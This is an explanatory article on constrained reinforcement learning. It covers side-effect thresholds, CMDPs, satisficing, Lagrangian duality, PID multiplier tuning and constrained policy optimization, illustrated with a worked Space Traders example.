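# Thresholds on Secondary Objectives: How They Are Chosen and How They Fail

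## What is a threshold on a secondary objective?

A threshold on a secondary objective is a fixed level that one quantity must reach, or must not exceed, while a system maximizes another quantity, the primary objective. A secondary objective, such as safety or low energy use, only has to be good enough, and the threshold defines what counts as good enough. For example, a firm might want its drones to deliver as many parcels a day as possible, with a threshold of at most one hard landing per thousand flights. Engineers and economists have long used such limits, which matter in artificial intelligence because a system that learns to maximize a single score tends to neglect whatever the score leaves out.

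### Side effects and two ways to limit them

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose job is to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. The objective covers one aspect of a large environment and gives no weight to the rest, so even a tiny advantage on the task can justify a major disruption elsewhere. Amodei and colleagues argue that such disruptions will tend to be harmful because the existing state of a room often reflects what people want.

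The designer can subtract reward for a broken vase, and that takes care of the vase. But the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and listing every such accident in advance may not be feasible. A more general repair needs some overall measure of side effects. Call the task score X and the measured side effects Y. There are then two obvious things to write down:

- maximize X, subject to Y ≤ d
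- maximize X − λY

d is a threshold, which Amodei and colleagues describe as a limited "budget" of impact. λ is a weight, chosen in advance, that converts side effects into lost task score. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) discusses the weighted version, where Y is the distance between the current state of the world and some baseline state.

The two formulas can lead to different choices about the same vase. Suppose knocking it over saves ten seconds. If the weight treats a broken vase as equal to eight seconds of delay, the robot breaks it, and if the weight is twelve seconds, the robot goes round. Under a threshold of zero broken vases, the robot goes round even if the detour takes an hour. Under a threshold of one, it breaks the vase to save a single second, because damage within the limit isn't penalized.

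Both formulas also depend on Y, which is hard to define. Distance from the starting state is a poor choice because the robot would then resist every change, including changes that people make. Amodei and colleagues suggest comparing the world with what would have happened if the robot had stayed passive, though they point out that suddenly doing nothing is far from passive for a robot carrying a heavy box.

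### Policies, totals and costs

Most of the technical work on these limits belongs to reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves its behaviour by trying actions and receiving rewards. The standard model is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states (the positions of the robot, the box and the vase), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly by assigning probabilities to several actions. An episode is one run from start to finish.

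Because chance plays a part, the same policy earns different totals in different episodes. Researchers therefore judge a policy π by its expected total reward, the average over all the ways an episode could go:

V_r(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1. When γ is below 1, later rewards count for less.

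A cost is a secondary quantity counted so that less is better, such as collisions. In OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, the example is a self-driving car: the reward is for getting from one point to another as fast as possible, and separate cost functions cover traffic safety. Costs add up over an episode just as rewards do, which gives an expected total cost V_c(π). A Markov decision process with such a limit attached is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, and Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give its most popular form:

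maximize V_r(π), subject to V_c(π) ≤ d

A policy that meets the limit is feasible. The solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected reward, so a policy that breaks the limit even slightly is excluded, however much reward it earns. If the solution meets the limit exactly, the threshold is binding; otherwise there is a margin between the level achieved and the level allowed. Learning algorithms often find the solution by adjusting a weight on the cost, called a Lagrange multiplier, during training. A floor works the same way as a ceiling, since requiring a success rate of at least 0.88 is the same as capping the failure rate at 0.12.

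### Good enough on one objective, or on all of them

The idea of choosing an option because it is "good enough" owes most to the economist Herbert Simon. Economic theory assumed a decision-maker who can rank every possible outcome and compute which action leads to the best one. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) objects that there was no evidence of people doing these computations in situations of any complexity. Simon proposed that people instead judge outcomes against an aspiration level. Someone selling a house may regard $15,000 as acceptable, anything more as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory. A rational seller would surely prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but one of Simon's reasons for treating them alike is that offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next.

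The scheme extends to several objectives that have no common unit, such as the salary, climate and prestige of a job. An outcome is satisfactory if every component reaches its own level, and the searcher takes the first satisfactory option found. The levels rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when such options are scarce. Simon called this behaviour satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". In a 1956 paper, quoted in Edge's *What Scientific Term or Concept Ought to Be More Widely Known?* (2017), he described an organism that cannot find the best course and settles for one that meets "some specified level of all of its needs".

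Satisficing sets an acceptable level for every objective, while a threshold on a secondary objective leaves the primary objective to be maximized. Simon illustrated the difference with an example from economic planning. A mobilization plan is feasible if it stays within the available work force and steel-making capacity, and it is optimal if no other feasible plan achieves more. If the plan only has to achieve a set amount, there is no longer an optimum to search for, because the payoff has become one more limit to satisfy. A CMDP satisfices on the cost but still maximizes the reward, so the agent has a reason to use all the cost the limit allows if doing so increases the reward. A pure satisficer has no such reason and stops once it finds a plan that meets all its levels.

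Some recent work leaves no objective open-ended. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, give an agent a set of acceptable values for several expected totals and ask only that the totals land inside it. For example, an instruction to buy ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples, for at most one euro each becomes a region in three dimensions (oranges, apples, money), and every point in the region is equally acceptable. Many policies usually qualify, so the agent can choose one that favours cautious actions. They avoid maximization because it tends to exploit errors in the objective through extreme or nonsensical behaviour. As they present it, the method requires a model of the environment and only works if the environment never returns to an earlier state. Most other work on thresholds keeps one objective open-ended.

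### The forms a threshold can take

A limit on an expected total is convenient, but it constrains only the average. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station without using more energy than its battery holds. Suppose nine trips in ten use 70% of the battery and the tenth would need 110%. The average is 74%, which is within the limit, but the car runs out of charge on one trip in ten. The driver wants a limit on each episode, so that the total stays within bounds every time. A limit on each step is stricter still. Speed limits are of this kind, since driving slowly now doesn't permit a driver to speed later. Wachi and colleagues note that the permitted level may change from step to step, as it does along a road.

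Designers can also limit the probability that anything goes wrong during an episode. This is difficult to optimize directly, and a common substitute is to limit the expected number of unsafe steps. The substitution is safe because an episode with any unsafe step has at least one, which gives

P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E(number of unsafe steps)

Keeping the right-hand side at or below 0.01 therefore keeps the probability at or below 0.01. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds this into the cost function. With T + 1 steps in an episode and a tolerated probability δ, each unsafe step costs 1 − δ/(T + 1) and each safe step costs −δ/(T + 1), so the total is the number of unsafe steps minus δ. Without discounting, keeping the expected total at or below zero guarantees the probability limit, and the guarantee is nearly exact when γ is close to 1. However, the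 substitute can reject a policy that meets the probability limit. A policy that enters a dangerous area in one episode out of a hundred, but then stays there for fifty steps, has a probability of 0.01 but an expected count of 0.5 unsafe steps.

A different approach builds the threshold into the ranking of policies. In plain lexicographic ordering, objectives have a strict order of importance, and a less important one matters only to break exact ties, much as the second letter of a word matters in a dictionary only when the first letters agree. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) identifies a condition under which no single reward number can express priorities this strict. They are also rigid: the slightest gain in safety outweighs any saving in time. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, study a version that relaxes this, thresholded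 lexicographic ordering (TLO), which clips the important objective at its threshold τ. To compare policies with values (u₁, u₂) and (v₁, v₂), where higher is better:

1. Compare min(u₁, τ) with min(v₁, τ). The larger wins.
2. If they are equal, compare u₂ with v₂. The larger wins.

Any two policies that reach τ tie at the first step, so the choice between them depends on the open-ended objective. When some policy is feasible, TLO and a CMDP with the same limit select the same policy. If no policy is feasible, the CMDP has no solution, while TLO still returns the policy that comes closest to the threshold. If no policy can meet all of several limits, TLO gives up the least important first. Tercan and Prabhu point out that one can get the same result from a series of CMDPs by imposing the most important limit, adding the next, and stopping when the problem becomes infeasible.

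Slack replaces the absolute level with a permitted shortfall from the best attainable value. Tercan and Prabhu give the example of a journey, where "in 30 minutes" is a threshold and "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could" is slack. The formal rule in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) keeps every policy whose value on the first objective is within ε of the maximum, then applies the next objective to the policies that remain. Slack can always be satisfied, because the best policy always qualifies, but it permits worse results when the best attainable value gets worse. If roadworks stretch the fastest route to two hours, 20% slack permits two hours and twenty-four minutes, whereas no route meets the thirty-minute threshold, which shows that something is wrong.

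*Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) uses slack in planning routes for a car that can drive itself only on some roads. For a tired driver, self-driving roads come first, with no slack. For a rested driver, travel time comes first, perhaps with some slack so that the route can include more self-driving stretches. The paper's "primary" objective is the one ranked first, even though the planner may accept less than the best result on it. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) applies slack to the vase problem. The agent may fall short of its best task performance by up to a set amount, and it uses that room to reduce side effects. This reverses "do X subject to a limit on Y", since the task has to be done well enough and the side effects should be as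 small as possible.

Operations researchers had versions of these ideas well before reinforcement learning researchers adopted them. The epsilon-constraint method optimizes one objective, sets limits on the others, and solves the problem repeatedly with different limits to trace out the available trade-offs. Goal programming sets a target for every objective and minimizes the shortfalls, which makes it closer to Simon's satisficing.

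### Space Traders

*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) uses a test problem that is small enough to solve by hand, although learning agents often get it wrong. A ship carries a shipment from planet A to planet B and returns to A with the payment. For each trip, the agent chooses a slow and safe route (Indirect), a medium one (Direct) or an instant but risky one (Teleport). If either trip fails, the mission ends.

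| Trip | Route | Chance of success | Time if it succeeds | Time if it fails | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | Indirect | 1.00 | 12 | – | 12 |
| A to B | Direct | 0.90 | 6 | 1 | 5.5 |
| A to B | Teleport | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B to A | Indirect | 1.00 | 10 | – | 10 |
| B to A | Direct | 0.90 | 8 | 7 | 7.9 |
| B to A | Teleport | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ship must complete the mission as quickly as possible, with a success probability of at least 0.88. Speed is therefore the primary objective and success the secondary one, even though TLO ranks success first. The ship makes two trips and has three routes for each, which gives nine deterministic policies. Each policy has a two-letter name, so DI means Direct on the way out and Indirect on the way back.

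| Policy | Success rate | Average time | Reaches 0.88? |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | 1.00 | 22 | yes |
| ID | 0.90 | 19.9 | yes |
| IT | 0.85 | 12 | no |
| DI | 0.90 | 14.5 | yes |
| DD | 0.81 | 12.61 | no |
| DT | 0.765 | 5.5 | no |
| TI | 0.85 | 8.5 | no |
| TD | 0.765 | 6.715 | no |
| TT | 0.7225 | 0 | no |

DI's totals combine the results of its two trips. The outward trip succeeds with probability 0.9 and the return trip always does, so the success rate is 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.90. The outward trip takes 5.5 on average. The return trip takes 10, but the ship makes it only if the outward trip succeeds, so it adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 and brings the average to 14.5. Every successful DI mission takes 16, but the average is lower because failed missions end early.

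With no threshold, the fastest policy is TT, which takes no time and loses more than a quarter of its missions. With a success-rate threshold of 0.88, only II, ID and DI qualify, and DI is the fastest of them, so it is the best single policy. Allowing slack on time can also select DI, which has the highest success rate among policies at most 15 units slower than the fastest.

The 0.88 applies to the average over many missions. Ding and colleagues distinguish this from problems where each episode has to be judged separately. For example, a patient choosing a treatment cares about their own outcome, not the average across patients. If every mission had to succeed, only II would remain.

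A small change in the threshold can leave the choice unchanged or switch it to a different option. Any threshold above 0.85 and up to 0.90 selects DI. A threshold of 0.85 selects TI, which takes 8.5, and a threshold of 0.91 selects II, which takes 22.

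## How does a constrained Markov decision process enforce a threshold?

The nine Space Traders policies fit in one table. With fifty states and three actions in each, there would be 3⁵⁰ deterministic policies, more than 10²³, and the best policy might not be among them. For a small environment with known probabilities, a linear program finds the best policy exactly without listing them all. In larger problems, most learning agents penalize the cost and adjust the weight of the penalty during training until the policy meets the limit.

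### The linear program

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and μ(s) is the probability of starting in state s. Taking action a in state s gives a reward r(s, a) and a cost c(s, a). A CMDP may have several costs, each with its own limit d.

The unknowns in the linear program are visit counts. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s during an episode, with later occasions discounted. Together these numbers form an occupancy measure, and the expected totals are simple sums over them:

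V_r = Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) and V_c = Σ x(s, a) c(s, a)

The counts have to balance, because an agent can act in a state only as often as it gets there. For every state s,

Σₐ x(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′)

The left side counts the actions taken in s. The right side counts the episodes that start in s plus the arrivals from every state s′ and action a′. The program maximizes V_r over all nonnegative counts that satisfy these equations and V_c ≤ d. The policy should then choose a in s with probability equal to x(s, a) divided by the total count for s.

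Eitan Altman's 1999 textbook is the standard account of this theory and builds on earlier work by Cyrus Derman, Lodewijk Kallenberg and Eugene Feinberg. Altman (1994), in *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations*, had already extended the program to countably infinite sets of states and actions. A policy that remembers the whole episode has no advantage over a memoryless one. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, proves this by applying the division rule to an arbitrary policy's counts and showing that the resulting memoryless policy has the same counts and therefore the same expected totals.

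For Space Traders, let x_I, x_D and x_T be the probabilities of taking the Indirect, Direct and Teleport routes on the outward trip, and let y_I, y_D and y_T be the corresponding counts for the return trip. There is no discounting. The program is:

- minimize 12x_I + 5.5x_D + 10y_I + 7.9y_D
- subject to x_I + x_D + x_T = 1
- y_I + y_D + y_T = x_I + 0.9x_D + 0.85x_T
- y_I + 0.9y_D + 0.85y_T ≥ 0.88

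The second equation balances the counts at planet B, since only ships that survive the outward trip can return. The last line is the threshold on success.

### Why the best policy may have to randomize

The solution is x_T = 0.8, x_I = 0.2 and y_I = 0.88, with all other variables at zero. The ship teleports out on 80% of missions, takes the Indirect route out on the other 20%, and always returns by the Indirect route. It reaches B with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.88 and never fails on the way back, so its success rate is exactly 0.88. The average time is 0.2 × 12 + 0.88 × 10 = 11.2, compared with 14.5 for DI, the best policy that doesn't randomize.

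Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020) noted in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that a mixture of policies can be both safer and faster than DI. Their mixture uses TI on 65% of missions and II on 35%. It leaves some margin above the 0.88 threshold, so a faster mixture would still be feasible.

| Policy | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| TI | 0.85 | 8.5 |
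| 80% TI, 20% II | 0.88 | 11.2 |
| DI | 0.90 | 14.5 |
| 65% TI, 35% II | 0.9025 | 13.225 |
| II | 1.00 | 22 |

Mixing policies helps because a mixture's expected time and success rate are weighted averages of those of its component policies. On a graph of time against success, the mixtures of TI and II therefore fill the straight line between those two policies. DI lies above this line because it takes longer than the mixture with the same success rate of 0.90, which has an expected time of only 13.0. Deterministic policies are isolated points on the graph, so when the threshold falls between two of them, a ship restricted to them must spend extra time on more safety than it needs.

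An optimal policy needs little randomization. A linear program always has an optimal solution at a corner of its feasible region, where the number of nonzero unknowns is at most the number of constraints, not counting the requirement that the unknowns be nonnegative. With |S| states and n limits, at most |S| + n counts are nonzero. Every state the agent visits needs at least one, so at most n are left for extra actions. One limit therefore requires randomizing in at most one state, and in Space Traders that state is planet A. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, prove the same bound for discounted problems with countably many states. They also show that some optimal policy randomizes only up to a certain step and is deterministic afterwards.

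Some designers will still object to the randomness. Vamplew and colleagues point out that many applications need more consistent outcomes than a mixture of such different policies gives. Szepesvári gives the example of a website where a random draw decides what each customer sees. Recording the random seed would make the decision reproducible, but the company would still have trouble explaining it to the customer.

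Ruling out randomization can reduce reward by as much as the whole difference between the best policy and the worst. It also makes the problem much harder to solve. Szepesvári explains why with a result of Feinberg's about routes through a network. Suppose the agent earns 1 each time it leaves its starting point, and a floor and a ceiling together fix its discounted total at exactly 1/(1 − γᴺ), where N is the number of points. A deterministic policy gets that total only by returning every N steps, having visited every other point once. Deciding whether such a tour exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-complete, so deciding whether any deterministic policy is feasible is NP-hard.

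### The price of a limit

A Lagrange multiplier λ turns the limit into a price. The Lagrangian is the reward minus a charge for exceeding the limit:

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ(V_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The original problem is equivalent to maximizing L against an opponent who sees the policy and then chooses λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, the opponent can raise λ without bound and drive L to minus infinity. The opponent's best choice against a policy that meets the limit is λ = 0, which leaves V_r.

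If the opponent moves first, λ is fixed and the term λd is a constant. The rest is an ordinary Markov decision process with reward r − λc, which standard learning algorithms can handle. Let D(λ) be the best score any policy can achieve for that λ, with λd included. A feasible policy's charge is zero or negative, so D(λ) is at least the best feasible reward. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes this upper bound.

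In Space Traders the reward is minus the time, and the threshold is a floor, so the Lagrangian is −time + λ(success − 0.88). Only three of the nine policies are ever best:

| Price λ | Best policy | Success rate | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 66.7 | TT | 0.7225 | −0.1575λ |
| 66.7 to 90 | TI | 0.85 | −8.5 − 0.03λ |
| above 90 | II | 1.00 | −22 + 0.12λ |

D(λ) reaches its minimum at λ = 90, where it equals −11.2, exactly the negative of the average time that the linear program found. This λ is the slope of the line from TI to II, since the extra 0.15 of success probability takes an extra 13.5 units of time. At that rate, each percentage point adds 0.9 units, so raising the threshold from 0.88 to 0.89 would increase the average time to 12.1.

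At the optimum, the price and the margin obey a rule called complementary slackness:

λ × (d − V_c) = 0

Either the Lagrange multiplier or the policy's margin over the threshold must be zero, so a positive multiplier means the threshold is binding. With a success threshold of 0.70 in Space Traders, TT would qualify with a margin of 0.0225, and its time is already zero, so taking more risk could not save any time. With a threshold of 0.88, any policy with a higher success rate could save time by teleporting slightly more often, so the threshold is binding. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, prove that a policy is optimal if it is feasible, satisfies this rule for some nonnegative multiplier, and always takes the best action when the constraint is weighted by that multiplier.

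The best policy uses up any allowance that earns reward, so a designer who wants a margin must set the threshold stricter than the acceptable level.

### When the price gives the right answer

The duality gap is the difference between the lowest value of D(λ) and the best feasible reward. It is zero in Space Traders if the ship may randomize. If the ship has to follow one of the nine deterministic policies, the best feasible reward is −14.5 while the lowest D(λ) is still −11.2, a gap of 3.3.

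Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the duality gap is zero for a general class of randomized policies if rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies every limit by a margin, a requirement known as Slater's condition. The result isn't obvious, because expected reward is not a concave function of the policy's probabilities, and problems without concavity can have a gap.

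Their proof uses visit counts. Take two thresholds and the best policy for each. Some third policy has visit counts halfway between theirs, so its reward and cost are also halfway between. The curve of best attainable reward against the threshold is therefore concave. A straight line can touch a concave curve at any point without crossing it, and the slope of that line is the Lagrange multiplier. Two decades earlier, Altman (1998) had shown in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that the duality gap is zero for linear programs over visit counts under appropriate conditions.

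A neural network can't represent every possible policy, so the gap reopens slightly. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network can match any policy to within an error ε, the resulting loss is at most ε/(1 − γ) times a factor that grows with the size of the rewards and the multipliers. At γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ alone multiplies the error by 100.

They tested this on a grid where the shortest path to the goal crosses an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. When the program computed the best policy exactly for each penalty weight, the gap effectively vanished. Taking only one learning step per penalty weight closed the gap more slowly, and coarser policies left a larger one. They acknowledge that most networks in use don't meet the theorem's assumption because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. Such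 a network can't represent an even choice between swerving left and swerving right without also assigning probability to driving straight ahead.

The theorem also assumes fixed transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs an example where a transition probability may lie anywhere in an interval and the policy is evaluated under the worst case. The duality gap is then positive, and it disappears when the interval shrinks to a single value. Methods that rely on finding the right Lagrange multiplier therefore lose their guarantee in such problems.

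Even a zero duality gap guarantees only that the penalized problem gives the correct best achievable value. At λ = 90, TI and II have the same score in Space Traders, and so does every mixture of them, including mixtures that break the limit. More generally, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that every optimal policy is among the best policies at the optimal λ, but a policy can be among the best at that λ without being optimal. An algorithm that finds the optimal λ and then solves for a policy may therefore return one that breaks the limit.

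### Training the multiplier

In practice nobody knows the right price in advance, so the algorithm learns it along with the policy. The basic method repeats these steps:

1. Hold λ fixed and train the policy on the combined reward r − λc.
2. Run the policy and estimate its expected cost V_c.
3. Replace λ with λ + η(V_c − d), or with zero if that is negative. Here η is a step size.

The update in step 3 follows from the dual problem, which is to minimize D(λ). If π is the best policy for the current λ, the slope of D(λ) is d − V_c(π). The update moves λ against this slope, so λ rises when V_c(π) is above the limit d and falls when it is below.

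The method can be run by hand on Space Traders. λ starts at 0, η is 100, and each round uses the exact best policy for the current λ. For the first five rounds the best policy is TT, which misses the threshold by 0.1575, so λ rises by 15.75 per round and reaches 78.75. The best policy is then TI, which misses by 0.03, so λ rises by 3 per round for four rounds and reaches 90.75. The best policy is then II, which beats the threshold by 0.12, so λ drops by 12 to 78.75 and the cycle repeats from TI.

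From then on, every five rounds contain four of TI and one of II. This is the optimal 80/20 mixture, and the averages over the cycle are exactly 0.88 and 11.2. But no single round uses the optimal policy, so someone who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets either TI, which breaks the limit, or II, which takes almost twice as long as necessary.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If the multiplier keeps updating while the agent acts, the agent's long-run averages satisfy every limit with probability one, and its reward comes within a fixed margin of the optimum. A smaller step size makes that margin smaller. The proof assumes a strictly feasible policy, bounded rewards and unbiased estimates of the averages. It doesn't show that the policy converges, and in some problems the policy never does.

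One remedy is to average the policies from many rounds. This is easy in Space Traders but difficult with neural networks, because averaging two networks' weights doesn't average their behaviour, and storing every network is impractical. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose training one policy that takes the multiplier λ as an extra input, and continuing to update λ after deployment so that it tracks how far the agent has fallen behind on each requirement. They tested this on an agent that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements.

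### Why the updates oscillate, and how to damp them

Deep reinforcement learning rarely solves for the best policy at each price. It changes the policy a little at a time, and this causes oscillations of a different kind. Suppose the ship always returns by the Indirect route and takes it on the outward trip with probability q. Its success rate is 0.85 + 0.15q and its average time is 8.5 + 13.5q. If q follows the slope of the Lagrangian while λ follows the shortfall in success, they change at these rates:

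- rate of change of q = 0.15λ − 13.5
- rate of change of λ = α(0.03 − 0.15q)

Here α is the learning rate for the multiplier. Differentiating the first line and substituting the second gives

acceleration of q = −0.0225α(q − 0.2)

This is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. The probability q swings around its optimal value of 0.2 and never settles. When q reaches 0.2, the shortfall is zero, but λ is at its highest or lowest point, so q keeps moving past the target.

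*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes the problem in terms of control engineering. The multiplier is a running sum of past violations, and a controller that responds only to such a sum is an integral controller, which tends to overshoot. Stooke and colleagues observed this while training a simulated robot in Safety Gym, where the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart.

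Their solution is the PID controller, which engineers use widely for machinery. It computes the multiplier from three quantities:

λ = K_I × (sum of past excess cost) + K_P × (current excess cost) + K_D × (rate at which the cost is rising)

The constants K_I, K_P and K_D set the strength of each term. In Space Traders, the K_P term adds −0.0225K_P × (rate of change of q) to the acceleration, which acts like friction, so q spirals in to 0.2 and stays there. The K_D term reacts to a rising cost before the cost reaches the limit, though Stooke and colleagues warn that it can cause instability. On the simulated robot, the PID version damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations. Damping can't help an algorithm that fully re-solves the problem at each value of λ, because its choice still jumps between TI and II at λ = 90.

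Researchers disagree about whether the policy or the multiplier should change faster. Convergence proofs usually assume a slow multiplier, so that the policy has time to adapt to each value of the multiplier. Szepesvári argues that the multiplier should instead change faster when the best policy has to randomize, and supports this with a simulation of one state and two actions. When the multiplier changed slowly, it converged, but the policy kept swinging between its extremes. With a slow policy and a fast multiplier, the policy converged, although slowly and with visible oscillation. Szepesvári had not seen a complete proof that this second scheme works in general.

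A policy that adapts slowly can make temporary violations larger. In one run of an experiment by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, the multiplier crossed the value that should have changed the agent's behaviour after about 382,000 training rollouts, but the policy didn't switch until about 390,000. The multiplier kept growing in the meantime, so the temporary violations were larger than with their own method.

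### Constrained policy optimization

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO; Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) is designed to keep the policy close to satisfying its constraints at every update. This matters if a robot is learning in the real world, where an early violation can break something.

Each update starts from the current policy π_k and looks for a better policy π nearby. The difficulty is predicting the cost of π from data that π_k collected. CPO uses the cost advantage A_c(s, a), which measures how much more cost action a leads to than the current policy's usual behaviour in state s. As *TRC* (2023) writes it out, in slightly different notation, the update maximizes the predicted gain in reward subject to two conditions:

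- V_c(π_k) + (1/(1 − γ)) × E[(π(a|s)/π_k(a|s)) × A_c(s, a)] ≤ d
- the average KL divergence between π_k and π is at most δ

The first condition predicts the new policy's cost by reweighting the old data according to how much more or less often π would choose each action. This prediction is accurate only for small changes, so the second condition limits the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The limit keeps π within a "trust region" where the prediction is still reasonable. The algorithm then solves a simplified version of this problem, using straight-line approximations of the reward and cost.

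Achiam and colleagues bound how far a single CPO update can exceed the limit in the worst case. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still describes CPO by this bound and a corresponding one on lost reward. An update can still exceed the limit, and the guarantee applies to an idealized update. The practical algorithm uses approximations because the version with the full guarantee would take very small steps. Stooke and colleagues add that CPO needs a time-consuming search at each update, and that simple multiplier methods had done as well or better in an earlier Safety Gym comparison.

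### When the optimal policy looks wrong later

In an ordinary Markov decision process, a policy that is optimal from the start is also optimal from every state it reaches. Many algorithms rely on this property, called Bellman's principle, to solve a long problem one step at a time. Haviv (1996) showed in *On constrained Markov decision processes* that a CMDP's only optimal policy can violate the principle.

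Space Traders violates it too. Under the 80/20 policy, only 88% of missions reach planet B, so the return trip has to succeed every time for the overall success rate to be 0.88. Judged from B alone, however, the Direct route home looks better than the Indirect route, because it succeeds 90% of the time, which is above 0.88, and is 2.1 units faster on average.

Chong and colleagues work through Haviv's example. The process starts by entering region 1 with probability one half, where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches state y, where the agent makes the only decision. Action a leads to region 2, which earns $10 per step. Action b leads to region 3, which earns $20 per step and has the process in bad states 10% of the time. The constraint limits the expected share of time in bad states to 12.5%.

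The optimal policy takes action a at y, because b would bring the total from the start to 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%, above the 12.5% limit. If the same limit were applied starting from y, b would be the better choice, since its 10% is within the limit and its reward is double. Chong and colleagues prove that a form of Bellman's principle still holds if the limit changes along the way. In this example, region 1 uses 10 of the 12.5 percentage points, which leaves 2.5 for a branch that occurs half the time, so the limit at y becomes 2.5/0.5 = 5%. The policy is optimal at y under that limit.

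The adjusted limit can also become too loose to constrain anything. In another of their examples, a person wants to be broke no more than 30% of the time on average and has a small chance of winning the lottery. Without a win, the prudent choice leaves them broke 20% of the time, less than the limit allows. If the chance of winning is one in a hundred, the limit after a win is (0.3 − 0.99 × 0.2)/0.01 = 10.2, or 1,020% of the time. The optimal policy for a winner is to squander the money, because winning is too rare for the resulting poverty to affect the average much.

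Szepesvári gives an even simpler example, in which only the first step counts. An agent that starts on the left can stay there and score zero on both objectives, or move right and score +1 on the primary objective and −1 on the secondary one. An agent that starts on the right scores +1 on both. The secondary average must be at least zero. If every episode starts on the left, the agent must always stay. If a quarter of episodes start on the right, it can move right in up to a third of the episodes that start on the left. The best behaviour in one state therefore depends on how often episodes start in another.

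This also complicates learning. In *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings*, Brantley, Dudík and colleagues (2020) analyse an agent that estimates an unknown environment from experience and solves the linear program for the estimated model before each episode. After k episodes, its average shortfall in reward and its average excess over the limits both shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√k. The best known proof for ordinary reinforcement learning relies on the optimal policy being optimal in every state. Constrained problems lack this property, so the paper's guarantee is weaker by a factor of √S, where S is the number of states.

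Haviv proposed requiring every run to satisfy the limit, so that a policy couldn't make up for a bad outcome on one branch with a good one on another. This removes the inconsistency and stops the lottery winner from squandering the money. But in Haviv's example it leaves no feasible policy, because half of all runs end up in region 1 whatever the agent does.

Chong and colleagues suggest applying limits only to what the agent's decisions can affect, here regions 2 and 3. Action b is then optimal both from the start and from y, but the overall time in bad states rises to 15%. The agent should take a if the 12.5% is a regulator's cap on a whole fleet, because unavoidable accidents still count towards it, and b if it is a standard for judging each decision.

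## Can a weighted penalty replace a threshold?

A fixed penalty can replace a threshold if the designer knows the right weight and each further reduction in the constrained quantity requires giving up more reward than the last. The right weight is then the Lagrange multiplier, and it leads to the same policy as the threshold. In many problems, the sacrifice doesn't grow this way. In Space Traders, no weight leads to the best deterministic policy, and a weight equal to the multiplier only produces a tie between policies. A penalty that applies only to the excess over the threshold can do better.

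### When a weight and a threshold agree

Imagine a warehouse robot that delivers more parcels when it drives faster but also has more collisions. With c collisions a day, up to 10, the most it can deliver is 100 + 20c − c² parcels. A limit of four collisions allows 164 parcels. The slope of the curve at that point is 20 − 2c = 12, so a small increase in collisions gains parcels at a rate of 12 per collision. If the designer drops the limit and subtracts 12 parcels for each collision, the robot maximizes

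100 + 20c − c² − 12c = 100 + 8c − c²

which is largest at c = 4, the same answer as before. A weight of 10 would give five collisions and a weight of 14 would give three. The slope changes all the way along the curve, so every limit has its own weight.

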